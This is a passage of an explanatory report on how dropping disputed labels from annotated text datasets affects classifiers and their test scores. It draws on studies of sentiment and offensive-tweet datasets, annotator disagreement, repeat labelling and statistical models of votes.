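# Text classifiers built on undisputed labels, and how they perform on real text

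## What disputed labels are and why datasets leave them out

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as spam and not spam, or offensive and acceptable comments. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and their builders then test them on other labelled examples that were not used in training. Both steps need a label for every text, but people who label text often disagree. Many dataset builders have dealt with this by dropping the texts people disagreed on, though the classifier will still have to sort texts like these when it is used.

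### From a tweet to a labelled dataset

In *Sentiment Analysis* (Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018), five annotators (people who assign labels to texts) labeled the tweet "i am really missing the food my family makes rn" ("rn" means "right now"). Two labeled it positive, two negative, and one objective, meaning that it expresses no feeling. The tweet's agreement level, the share of annotators who chose the most common label, is 2 of 5.

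*Developing a Successful SemEval Task in Sentiment Analysis of Twitter* describes how Nakov, Rosenthal and colleagues built a dataset for the 2013 round of SemEval, a series of public competitions for language software. They downloaded millions of tweets over a year, used software to pick out names, and kept tweets about names that came up often around a particular date. Most of these expressed no feeling, so the team also dropped tweets that contained no word with a clear positive or negative score in a sentiment dictionary. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then labelled each remaining tweet. The label with the most votes became the majority label, the only one the dataset keeps. The team threw out tweets with tied votes because they were "likely to be controversial cases".

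This step would have removed the homesick tweet, whose votes split two, two and one. The remaining tweets were divided into 9,728 for training the classifier, 1,654 for adjusting it (development data) and 3,813 for computing its final score (test data). The test tweets came from a later period and covered different topics.

Some tweets stay in a dataset even though annotators disagreed about them. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues give another example, a tweet about a fifteen-year-old with an expensive phone, which three annotators called objective and two called negative. A majority rule keeps it as "objective", the same label it gives when all five annotators call a tweet about a lunch meeting objective. A soft label would preserve the difference by recording the split as 60% objective and 40% negative.

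In this report, a clear item is a text that all or nearly all annotators labeled the same way, and a disputed item is one on which they split. Researchers use different cutoffs for agreement, so comparisons of their figures must take the cutoff into account.

### Scores, and what happens to them outside the test

We can define the usual scores with an invented example. A company wants to find complaints in tweets. Its test set has ten tweets, four of them complaints, and the classifier gives each tweet a number between 0 and 1. The complaints get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The other six get 0.7, 0.55, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The company flags every tweet above 0.5, so it flags five tweets, three of which are complaints.

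- **Precision** is the share of flagged tweets that really are complaints: 3 of 5, or 0.60.
- **Recall** is the share of complaints that the classifier flagged: 3 of 4, or 0.75.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. It is low whenever either one is low.
- **ROC AUC** ignores the 0.5 threshold. It is the chance that a random complaint gets a higher number than a random non-complaint. There are 24 such pairs here and the complaint wins 20 of them, so the value is about 0.83.

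With three or more classes, researchers usually compute an F1 score for each class and average the scores. Macro F1 is the plain average. Weighted F1 weights each class by its size, so a classifier that does well on the largest class can have a high weighted F1 while doing badly on the small ones.

The company then runs the classifier on the live stream, where only 4 tweets in 100 are complaints, compared with 4 in 10 in the test set. If the classifier still catches three-quarters of complaints and wrongly flags a third of everything else, then out of 1,000 tweets it flags 30 of the 40 complaints and 320 other tweets. Precision drops from 0.60 to about 0.09, while recall and ROC AUC don't change. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was built or tested on and the data it is used on. Here the shift is in the base rate, the share of all texts that belong to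 the class. Slang, topics, writers and the share of disputed text can shift too. A builder who drops disputed items from a test set directly causes a shift in the share of disputed text.

### Why annotators disagree

Some splits are mistakes, as when someone clicks the wrong button or stops concentrating after a few hundred tweets. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only texts with at least four annotators because, with three, a lone dissent may be just "a wrong click". Two people making a mistake on the same text is much rarer, perhaps a hundred times rarer by the estimate it cites. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, cites an experiment on four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time. Probably not all of that is carelessness, since a person torn between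 two readings could also answer differently on different days.

Unclear guidelines also cause annotators to disagree. Many projects only ask whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral. In *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation*, Mohammad collects sentences that are hard to label this way, such as "The war has created millions of refugees." The event is terrible but the writer shows no emotion, and the instructions don't specify which to label. Mohammad suggests asking instead what kind of language the speaker is using. "Yay! France beat Germany 3–1" would then be positive because of the "Yay!", whichever team the annotator supports. Better instructions can only help so much, because annotators may not read or follow them if they are long and subtle.

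Other texts are ambiguous no matter how good the labeling instructions are. "Why do we have to quibble every time?" can be a plain question or a sign of frustration. "Glad to see Hillary's lies being exposed" expresses happiness about the exposure and hostility toward the lies, and probably toward Hillary.

Some texts are unclear only because the annotator can't see their context. The words alone often don't show whether a retweet signals approval or scorn, or whether a tweet is sarcastic. Nakov and colleagues collected tweets that their writers had tagged as sarcastic, removed the tag, and asked annotators whether each tweet was sarcastic on its own. The annotators could answer with a definite yes, "probably sarcastic," or no.

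Annotators also disagree because they hold different values, for example about whether a court ruling in favour of gay marriage is good news. Xu and Jurgens report that moral values affect judgments of offensiveness more than geography or cultural background does, and that members of a community label gang-related language differently from academics. They also caution that on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar, demographic traits do not consistently explain who disagrees with whom.

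In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses "error" for mistakes such as lapses of attention and "human label variation" for splits in which more than one answer is plausible. The distinction is useful, but a vote count isn't enough to tell which kind of split occurred. In a 3–2 vote, the two in the minority may have been tired, or they may have seen something that the other three missed.

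### How much text the builders threw away

Kenyon-Dean and colleagues went through four well-known datasets for Twitter sentiment and looked up what had happened to the disputed tweets.

| Dataset | Tweets | Annotators per tweet | What leads to removal | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama-McCain Debate | 3,238 | 3 | Less than two-thirds agreement | 1,087 (33.6%) |
| STS-Gold | 3,000 | 3 | Anything short of unanimity | 794 (26.5%) |
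| SemEval 2013–14 | 17,048 | 5 | No majority | Not reported |
| SemEval 2017 | 12,379 | 5 | Nothing | 0 |

The Obama-McCain Debate dataset, in the first row, was released with every tweet and its votes, and later researchers did most of the filtering. Their rule was looser than the one for STS-Gold, which *Evaluation datasets for Twitter sentiment analysis* (2013) introduced, but it removed a larger share of tweets. The share removed therefore depends on the tweets and the label choices as well as the cut-off.

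The percentage of tweets discarded from SemEval 2013–14 cannot be calculated. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues list 17,048 tweets as annotated, but that is exactly the number left in the Twitter training, development and test sets that Nakov and colleagues published. The number originally annotated and the number discarded are both missing.

SemEval 2017 kept every tweet, including those whose labels were disputed. When no label got three of the five votes, the organisers turned the labels into numbers from −2 to 2 and averaged them. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues point out that a tweet with two "strongly negative" votes, two "strongly positive" and one "neutral" would come out as neutral, even though four of the five annotators thought it expressed strong sentiment.

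In their own dataset, the cut-off greatly affects how much data is lost. Each of the 7,026 tweets had five annotators, and 553 tweets (7.9%) had no label with at least three votes. Dropping those and the tweets whose top label got exactly three votes removes 2,521 tweets, or about 36% (the paper's text has 34%, but its table gives the higher figure).

### The case for dropping them, and the main objection

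The makers of STS-Gold said they did not want "noisy data". This reflects a view of labelling that *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) spells out, in which each text has one true label, annotators are trying to find it, and disagreement is a sign that something interfered. If that is right, a label that won by three votes to two has a fair chance of being wrong. A wrong label in a test set could penalise a classifier for a correct answer, and one in a training set could teach the classifier a mistake. Plank, who criticises the general practice, accepts the assumption of a single truth for questions on which people strongly agree, such as whether "learn" is a verb.

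Kenyon-Dean and colleagues doubt that noise explains much of the disagreement about sentiment, because these datasets also contain many tweets with unanimous labels, which careless annotators would be unlikely to produce. Their own annotators had to get 8 of 10 test questions right before starting and stay at 80% on hidden ones afterwards, and they still disagreed. This evidence is decent but not conclusive, because the test questions covered only tweets with a clear label. Good annotators had protested when the team included mixed ones. Passing the test shows that an annotator was paying attention, but some of the later disagreements could still have been mistakes.

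Their main objection doesn't depend on who is right about noise. A builder can remove disputed tweets only after paying several people to label them. A tweet arriving in a live system has no labels yet, so nobody can tell whether people would dispute it, and the system has to handle it anyway. A test set without disputed tweets therefore measures performance on a selection that nobody can make in actual use.

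Disputed text is hard for both people and classifiers to spot. The STS-Gold annotators could choose "other" when a tweet was hard to label. All three chose it for just 4 tweets, but they failed to agree on 794. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues offered a "complicated" label, which a majority chose for 62 tweets, while no label had a majority on another 553. Annotators often seem to settle on an answer without noticing that others would choose a different one. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to find the complicated and disputed tweets, but it missed most of them.

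The objection is strong against filtered test sets, because a system that will have to classify disputed text should be tested on it. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues overstate the objection to filtered training sets when they write that a system trained on such data will "inevitably mislabel" disputed tweets. A classifier trained only on clear examples might still pick the majority label on many 3–2 tweets, and a 2–2–1 tweet has no majority label for any classifier to match. Experiments are needed to show whether a system should also be trained on disputed text.

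### How common the practice is now

Discarding disputed items seems to be a minority practice, at least among dataset builders who report their method. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviews 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse. For 48 of them the builders used a majority vote, for 27 they brought in extra annotators, for 8 they held meetings to settle disagreements, and for 9 they discarded disputed items. For another 31 they don't report a method. Five of the nine datasets with discarded items also used a majority vote, so discarding is often a way to handle texts that the vote fails to settle. None of the nine is newer than 2021, which might mean that the practice is fading or that fewer people mention it.

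For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 research papers. For 2022 to 2025, 12.0% of tasks used a majority vote, 5.5% used discussion until the annotators agreed, and 0.6% kept soft labels. Each of the other methods, such as asking an expert or a third annotator to decide, accounted for less than 3%. The largest group, 75.6% of tasks, had no explicit way of resolving disagreement. This group includes tasks with one annotator per item or simple averaging of ratings. The audit does not count the discarding of disputed items separately. It found that 23.9% of tasks involved filtering or quality control after annotation, but how much of this removed disputed items is unknown.

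So nobody has a reliable figure for 2025 or 2026. Researchers' opinions have changed more visibly. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) still describes majority voting as standard practice, and criticizes it for overwriting the views of minorities. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) says that researchers increasingly question the idea of one correct label per item, and Xu and Jurgens describe a shift towards treating disagreement as information. However, many older datasets are still around, and a score on one of them depends partly on the choices its builders made.

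### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Test-set filtering means removing disputed items from the data used to score a classifier. This can change the score, but it doesn't change the classifier. In the complaints example, suppose the annotators had disagreed only on the three tweets that the classifier got wrong, which were two false alarms and one missed complaint. Removing those tweets would raise F1 from 0.67 to 1.0. This example assumes that all of the classifier's mistakes are on disputed tweets. For a real classifier, the share of mistakes that fall on disputed texts has to be measured.

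Training-set filtering means removing disputed items from a classifier's training data. This changes the classifier, which could be better if the removed labels were mostly wrong, or worse because it has less data to learn from and fewer examples near the border between two classes.

A researcher can find out which only by training one classifier with the disputed items and one without, and scoring both on the same test set. Nakov and colleagues discarded their tied tweets before splitting the data, so neither the training set nor the test set contains them. Nobody can run the comparison on a dataset like that unless its builders kept the discarded tweets and the annotators' votes on them.

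## Sorting a dataset by how far annotators agree

Sorting a dataset by agreement starts with storing every vote. One row per vote is enough, with the text, a code for the annotator, the label and the date. For *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected five votes on each of more than 10,000 tweets. They share the dataset without worker IDs so that nobody can infer an individual's preferences, but this also means outsiders can't check whether a few people cast most of the dissenting votes.

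The dataset's builder discards votes from careless annotators, counts the remaining votes on each item and groups the items by how far the annotators agree. With five annotators and two possible labels, the groups are 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. The dataset's documentation should give the share of items in each group and explain how the builder chose the texts, because the shares depend heavily on that choice.

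### Removing careless annotators

Leonardelli and colleagues had three linguists label a pool of tweets as offensive or not, and used the tweets all three agreed on as test items. Every batch of five tweets on Mechanical Turk contained a test item, and they discarded the batch if the worker got that item wrong. At the end they removed all workers who had scored below 70% on the test items. This left 10,753 of the 11,700 selected tweets with five votes.

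Since the test items were all clear, workers with unusual opinions about disputed tweets could still pass. Checking workers against the majority on every item would be much riskier. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes earlier research on managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Replacing annotators won't resolve disagreement caused by unclear instructions, and if the question is a matter of opinion, it removes the people with the less common opinion.

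Screening out annotators who get obvious examples wrong may not change the agreement levels much. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) mixed obvious examples of hate speech into a labelling task. Of the 28 people who finished it, 6 mislabelled at least one of these examples, but the agreement scores were about the same with and without those six.

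A newer problem is that some crowdworkers get a language model to do the work, which makes their labels agree too closely. Two of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed were struggling to prevent this. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled 1,000 texts twice, and its two sets of labels had an agreement score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two different models scored 0.80 with each other, and their agreement with crowdworkers was notably lower. Five workers who all consult a chatbot could therefore make a disputed text look clear, and so could a builder who runs one model five times to save money.

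### What three or five votes can show

An agreement level is an estimate from a small sample. If 30% of people would call a certain tweet offensive, the chance that three annotators all say "offensive" is 0.3³ = 0.027, and the chance that they all say "not offensive" is 0.7³ = 0.343, so they are unanimous 37% of the time. With five annotators, the chance of a unanimous vote is 0.3⁵ + 0.7⁵, or 17%. The table gives this chance for other tweets, assuming that annotators are a random sample of people and vote independently.

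| Share of people who would say "offensive" | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 10 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 30% | 37% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.2% |

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 tweets, 600 are tweets that only 2% of people would call offensive, and the other 400 are tweets that 30% would call offensive. With three annotators, about 565 of the 600 and 148 of the 400 get a unanimous vote, so 21% of the "clear" set consists of tweets that 30% of people would call offensive. With five annotators this share falls to 11%, and with ten to about 2%.

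Requiring all ten votes to agree, though, also excludes about 110 of the 600 easy tweets, most of them because of a single dissenting vote each. Accepting nine votes out of ten keeps 590 of the easy tweets but lets about 60 of the others back in.

The majority label is uncertain too. If 30% of people find a tweet offensive, a majority of three annotators will label it offensive 22% of the time, and a majority of five will do so 16% of the time.

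A similar pattern appears in real data. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) collected new labels for natural language inference, a task in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another. Twelve of their items had unanimous labels in the original dataset, and the new labels varied even on those. Twelve items is very few, but the variation is what the arithmetic predicts.

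### How common disputed text is

Leonardelli and colleagues deliberately included many difficult tweets, so their dataset can't directly show how common such tweets are. They began with 400,000 English tweets from 2020 that contained hashtags or keywords about Covid-19, the US presidential election or Black Lives Matter. They trained five slightly different classifiers on an existing dataset of abusive tweets and ran them on all 400,000. The five classifiers agreed on about 92% of the tweets, split 4–1 on 5% and 3–2 on 3%. The team picked equal numbers from each of these three groups for people to label, and made sure that most of the classifiers had classified half of the selected tweets as offensive.

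The human annotators were unanimous on 42.2% of the selected tweets, split 4–1 on 29.4% and split 3–2 on 28.5%. To estimate the shares in the full pool, the team undid the selection:

1. They sorted all 400,000 tweets into six groups, according to which label most of the classifiers chose and how many chose it.
2. For each group, they looked up how people had voted on the tweets they labelled. Where all five classifiers had said "not offensive", people split 3–2 on 158 of 1,925 tweets, or 8%. Where all five had said "offensive", people split 3–2 on 699 of 2,097, or 33%.
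3. They applied these rates to the number of tweets in each group and added up the results.

The five classifiers were unanimous on 68.5% of the pool, split 4–1 on 19.1% and split 3–2 on 12.4%. The disputed share is much lower than in the labelled sample because most of the pool is text that all five classifiers marked as harmless.

Going by the published figures, that harmless-looking group makes up about 83% of the pool, so more than half of the projected 12.4% comes from the 158 tweets in step 2. Leonardelli and colleagues give no margin of error, but by a rough calculation the sampling error is only about one percentage point either way. A more serious weakness is that the pool covers only three heated topics in one year on one platform, so the estimate may not carry over to product reviews, private messages, or even other tweets.

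The team also collected new votes on 1,173 test tweets from OffensEval 2020, a public competition on detecting offensive language, and got similar shares. They call this initial evidence that the distribution might be a "natural" one for Twitter. The evidence is weak because the OffensEval organisers had deliberately included extra offensive tweets, and the instructions for this sample counted all profanity as offensive, which probably prevented some disagreements.

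| Tweets | Possible labels | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardelli and colleagues, 10,753 selected for difficulty | 2 | 42.2% | 29.4% | 28.5% | – |
| Their projection onto 400,000 | 2 | 68.5% | 19.1% | 12.4% | – |
| Their sample of 1,173 from OffensEval | 2 | 75.6% | 14.7% | 9.6% | – |
| Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, 7,026 on everyday topics | 4 | 34.4% | 29.7% | 28.0% | 7.9% |

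The sentiment tweets in the last row have the lowest share of unanimous votes, even though Kenyon-Dean and colleagues didn't select for difficulty and most of the tweets were about food, sport, media and gadgets. This is probably partly because annotators had four labels, which gave them more ways to differ. With two labels, five votes always produce a majority.

The share of disputed text varies. If "disputed" means that no label got more than three of five votes, the share is about 12% in the projection and 36% for the sentiment tweets.

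Disputes can also be more common in one class than in another, which an overall share doesn't show. In the projected pool, people split 3–2 on 9% of the tweets that a majority called not offensive, but on 39% of those that a majority called offensive. The tweets that an offensive-tweet classifier looks for are therefore much more disputed than the overall 12.4% suggests. Similarly, in the sentiment data, 78% of the unanimous tweets were objective, compared with 50% of those whose top label got exactly three votes.

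### Asking the same person twice

The right response to a disputed item depends on why annotators disagreed. Harvey and colleagues recommend retraining or removing annotators who make mistakes, rewriting instructions that leave the answer open, and reprocessing or dropping texts that contain too little information. When Leonardelli and colleagues read the tweets that split their annotators 3–2, they found many that lacked necessary context, such as "Should a thrown this clowns bike off the bridge!" They also found rhetorical questions and outbursts aimed at nobody in particular. They concluded that most of the disagreement was genuine, but judging this by reading examples is subjective.

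A more systematic check is to ask the same people again after they have had time to forget their answers. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) did this in *Consistency is Key*, with 16 crowdworkers and a two-week gap. The 25% inconsistency figure that Xu and Jurgens cite comes from this experiment, which used 50 texts with high disagreement from each of four datasets, including Leonardelli and colleagues' offensive tweets and Kenyon-Dean and colleagues' sentiment tweets. On the offensive tweets, people repeated their own label 74.4% of the time and matched another annotator 68.3% of the time. On the sentiment tweets, the figures were 69.2% and 63.6%.

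On the offensive tweets, people disagreed with their own earlier label 25.6% of the time and with other people's labels 31.7% of the time. If they held firm and opposing views, they would often disagree with others but almost never with themselves. If they all labelled a tweet by flipping the same weighted coin, the two rates would be equal. The first rate is about four-fifths of the second, so that share of the disagreement could come from individuals wavering. This is a small experiment, but it suggests that many disputed tweets don't divide people into two settled camps.

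Having annotators label the same text twice can't separate carelessness from real doubt. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that low agreement between people combined with high self-agreement indicates subjectivity, and that low agreement of both kinds indicates ambiguity or poor work. To test this, they had two researchers label each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. These labels were unrelated to the agreement figures. However, the two researchers barely agreed about the sentiment tweets (0.11, where 0 is chance level), so the test may have failed because people can't reliably make these judgments by eye.

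People can also change their minds because they have come to understand the task better. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated a set of texts a second time for how subjective they were. Their new ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher than either person's correlation with their own first ratings. Some of this was bound to happen, since the set included texts on which the first ratings had been especially far apart. But if the annotators had also settled on a shared idea of "subjective", their first ratings reflected an earlier understanding of the task rather than carelessness.

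Consistent mistakes cause the opposite problem, because an annotator who misreads the instructions will give the same wrong answer twice and look reliable.

Repeat labelling is still cheap and useful, partly because a builder can turn the answers into an error rate when scoring a classifier. It also finds unreliable annotators whom test items miss. In the hate speech experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, self-agreement ranged from 20% to 91.6% among the 22 people who had passed every attention check. On a yes-or-no question, 20% is far worse than guessing, so that person may have mixed up the answers in one round. The majority label was steadier than most individuals' labels but still changed between rounds on about one text in nine. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that reported measuring self-agreement in an archive of more than 80,000.

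### Asking for reasons

When annotators explain their labels, others can check the reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators with training in linguistics assign one or more labels to each of 500 natural language inference items and write a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four annotators judged whether each reason made sense, including their own, without being told who had written it. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own reason.

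For one item, annotators judged whether "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5" follows from the statement that the price might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. Two said the statement doesn't settle the question, since it gives no maximum price. One said the claim follows, and one said the statement contradicts it because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." In the second round, these last two annotators both rejected their own reasons, so only one of the three labels remained.

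Across the dataset, the review cut the number of different labels from 878 to 749, so about 15% were errors by this definition. Much of the disagreement remained, with an average of 1.5 labels per item, down from about 1.8.

The results also show that vote counts are a poor way to identify errors. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels from fewest votes to most, only 42 of the first 100 were errors. For each of the other 58, at least one person who had chosen the label still stood by their reasoning a month later. A builder who deletes minority votes as errors would probably delete more considered opinions than errors. These annotators were trained, and the share of errors could be higher among crowdworkers.

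The method can't fully distinguish annotators who correct a mistake from those who are persuaded, because they all see everyone else's reasons when they review their own. In the newspaper example, two of the other annotators still accepted the "contradicts" reason after the annotator who wrote it no longer did. The method would probably find few errors on questions of value, since someone who finds a joke offensive is unlikely to reject their own explanation a month later. It is also slow, as each annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or roughly 20 minutes per item.

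Annotators' written reasons can also reveal disagreement that their labels don't show. Jiang and colleagues found that in about 13% of their data, annotators had chosen the same label but understood the text differently.

### Statistical models

Statistical models look for patterns across the whole table of votes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, applied one to the second-round judgments in VariErr NLI. It treats the chance that a judge accepts a reason as the result of several separate influences:

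log-odds of acceptance = constant + item + judge + writer + pairing of writer and judge

The model estimates the standard deviation of each influence as 1.08 for judges, 0.97 for items, 0.48 for pairings and 0.13 for writers. Whether a reason was accepted therefore depended about as much on who was judging as on the item. Chew and colleagues conclude that the annotators had stable individual interpretations and weren't all aiming at one true answer.

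Four judges provide limited evidence for that conclusion. A strict judge may interpret a text the same way as a lenient one but demand a better explanation. Two people who often accept each other's reasons may share a bad shortcut, such as looking for matching words. Chew and colleagues mention the second possibility and call the method "evidence toward, not a proof of" real variation in interpretation.

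Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) present *NUTMEG*, a model that uses information about who the annotators are. An older model, MACE, assumes that each item has one true label, and that annotators either give it or "spam", meaning they answer out of habit without regard to the text. NUTMEG instead allows one true label per group of annotators, such as one for men and one for women. It jointly estimates each group's label for each item, each annotator's chance of giving their group's label honestly, and what each annotator tends to answer when spamming. A woman who often disagrees with the men but agrees with the other women keeps a high reliability score, while one who agrees with nobody gets a low score and her labels count for less.

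Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated votes from 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group. NUTMEG's reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The simulation was a favourable test for NUTMEG because it generated votes using much the same assumptions about annotators that NUTMEG is built on.

The smaller a group of annotators is, the more votes per item it takes to recover the group's labels. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five votes per item were enough to recover its labels with 92% accuracy. At 10%, it would have taken more than 15. Five are too few at that size because five random annotators include nobody from the minority 59% of the time. Recruiting more people from that group would be cheaper than collecting more votes from everyone.

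On real data, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted how each group would vote on politeness better than classifiers trained on majority labels, MACE's labels or the raw votes, but for offensiveness there was no significant difference. Ivey and colleagues looked through the offensiveness data and found that most of the examples were highly subjective, such as encouraging messages with vulgar words. They suspect that opinions on these didn't depend on the annotator's group. NUTMEG can't represent disagreement within a group, because it treats any departure from the group's label as spam. It therefore can't distinguish a careful annotator who disagrees with their group from one who isn't reading the texts.

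## What removing disputed items from the test set does to the score

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 texts, 900 of them clear and 100 disputed. Its answers match the majority label on 95% of the clear texts and 60% of the disputed ones. It gets 855 + 60 = 915 texts right, an accuracy of 91.5%. If the builder drops the disputed texts, the accuracy rises by 3.5 points to 855 out of 900, or 95%.

In general, let d be the share of disputed items, a the accuracy on clear items and b the accuracy on disputed ones. Then:

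accuracy on everything = (1 − d)a + db = a − d(a − b)

If a classifier's accuracy is a on undisputed items and b on disputed ones, and a fraction d of the test set is disputed, removing the disputed items raises the score from (1 − d)a + db to a, an increase of d(a − b). The increase is small when few items are disputed, even if the gap between a and b is wide, but a modest gap matters a lot when half the items are disputed.

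The formula correctly gives the overall accuracy of a classifier tested on HateXplain, a dataset of posts that three annotators each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, on the majority labels. It matched the majority label on 80.1% of unanimous posts and 57.9% of the rest. The annotators had split on 950 of the 1,924 test posts, so d is 0.494 and the formula gives 0.801 − 0.494 × 0.222 = 0.691, the overall accuracy in the paper. (The paper gives the size of the test set as 1,892, but its counts for the three classes add up to 1,924, and only the larger number reproduces the overall score.) If the builders had kept only unanimous posts in the test set, as the makers of STS-Gold did with their tweets, this classifier would have scored 80% instead of 69%.

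### When nobody scored the disputed items

Readers of a paper often know a, the accuracy on the items kept, but not b, the accuracy on the items removed, because the builder discarded the disputed items before testing anything. They can still calculate limits for the accuracy on the full set. It is a(1 − d) if the classifier would have got every removed item wrong, and a(1 − d) + d if it would have got them all right. The width of this range is d, the share of items removed. STS-Gold lost 26.5% of its tweets, so a classifier with 90% accuracy on the rest could have between 66% and 93% on the full set. Readers can't calculate these limits for SemEval 2013–14 because nobody knows how many tweets the organisers discarded.

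*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that detect from a language model's internal activity whether a concept such as ambition or envy is present. The team needed thousands of labelled sentences to train them, so they had the language model GPT-4o label the sentences and checked its work against people. Four annotators labelled 397 texts for ambition and 500 for envy, and could flag a text as "borderline". The team then dropped the most doubtful texts. They kept a text if all four annotators agreed and at most one had flagged it. They also kept three-to-one splits if nobody, or only the dissenter, had flagged the text, so the filtered sets still contain some disagreement.

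| Concept | Texts labelled | Texts kept | Share removed | Reported accuracy | Limits for all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 397 | 360 | 9.3% | 98% | 88.9% to 98.2% |
| Envy | 500 | 471 | 5.8% | 93% | 87.6% to 93.4% |

GPT-4o looks five points better at ambition than at envy, but the two ranges overlap, so it could be worse at ambition over all the texts. The extremes of the ranges are unlikely. If it matched the majority label on 60% of the removed texts, in line with the HateXplain result, its accuracy would be about 94.5% for ambition and 91% for envy.

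Abdelwahab and colleagues kept rewriting GPT-4o's instructions until its accuracy on the labelled examples passed 90%, which probably makes all their figures a little optimistic, and the limits don't account for this. They also report 92% for two other concepts, investigation and democracy, but each had only one annotator, so nobody can tell which of those texts are disputed.

The limits are also only as accurate as the value of d. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) use the same reasoning to estimate the share of texts in a category. They count every ambiguous text first as outside the category and then as inside it, which gives a range. They advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever a second answer is defensible. Calling too many texts ambiguous only widens the range, but missing some can make it too narrow to contain the right answer.

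### Scores at each level of agreement

To do better than these limits, someone has to keep the disputed items and score them separately.

Kenyon-Dean and colleagues compared scores on sentiment tweets with different levels of annotator agreement, using logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Its inputs were counts of words and word pairs, averaged word vectors, and scores from a sentiment dictionary. They divided the tweets into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. Macro F1 was .803 on unanimous tweets, .680 on four-to-one tweets and .533 on three-to-two tweets. It was .669 on all three groups together, which still leaves out the 8.75% of tweets that had no majority label or that a majority called complicated. Of the 553 tweets without a majority label, 424 had two labels tied for first place, so there is no single label to score against.

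Kenyon-Dean and colleagues point out that macro F1 rises with agreement, just as weighted F1 does. Macro F1 counts each class equally, so its rise eases the worry that a classifier could do well on unanimous tweets just by favouring the objective class, which most of them belong to. A lopsided mix of classes usually lowers macro F1, because the rare classes get more false positives for each true case. The unanimous tweets may therefore be easier than the scores suggest.

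The largest collection of classifiers comes from OffensEval 2020. Leonardelli and colleagues took the 81 entries (out of 85) with an F1 above .75 and scored each one on the 1,173 tweets for which they had collected new votes. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned BERT on those of their own tweets that had at least four of five votes for one label. They balanced the data between offensive and inoffensive tweets, so class mix is not a concern.

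In all of these studies, the same votes decide both an item's label and how disputed it is. Nakamura and colleagues avoid this. They took yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is about gun control, from 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts from each study. The three researchers labelled every text separately, using the same written instructions as 13 language models, which ranged from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 (2026). They then set aside one person's labels, called a text clear if the other two agreed, and measured how often each model matched the labels they had set aside. They repeated this for each person and averaged the results.

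*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model used as a judge of conversations, with five human labels for each turn. On a two-way choice, the model matched the winning label 93% of the time when all five people agreed and 75.5% when only two did. On a finer rating scale, the figures were 63% and 34%, probably because many people who agree on the direction of a rating disagree about its strength. A builder can therefore raise the score by merging neighbouring categories, without removing any text.

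| Test items | Classifier | Measure | All agree | 4 of 5 | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment tweets | Logistic regression | Macro F1 | .803 | .680 | .533 (3 of 5) |
| OffensEval tweets | 81 competition entries | F1 | .915 | .817 | .656 (3 of 5) |
| Balanced offensive tweets | BERT | F1 | .860 | .768 | .574 (3 of 5) |
| HateXplain posts | BERT | Accuracy | .801 | – | .579 (2 of 3) |
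| Political texts, 7 more reliable studies | 13 language models | Match with third person | .89 | – | .66 (1 of 2) |
| Political texts, 7 less reliable studies | 13 language models | Match with third person | .81 | – | .65 (1 of 2) |
| Conversation turns, two-way choice | Language model as judge | Match with winning label | .93 | – | .755 (2 of 5) |

In every row, the score is 16 to 29 points lower on the most disputed items than on the clearest ones. This holds for both a word-counting method from 2018 and language models from 2026. The rows use different measures and cut-offs, so they can't be meaningfully ranked.

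### How far the overall score moves

A large drop on disputed items can mean a small drop overall. Weighting the three OffensEval scores by the share of tweets at each agreement level gives:

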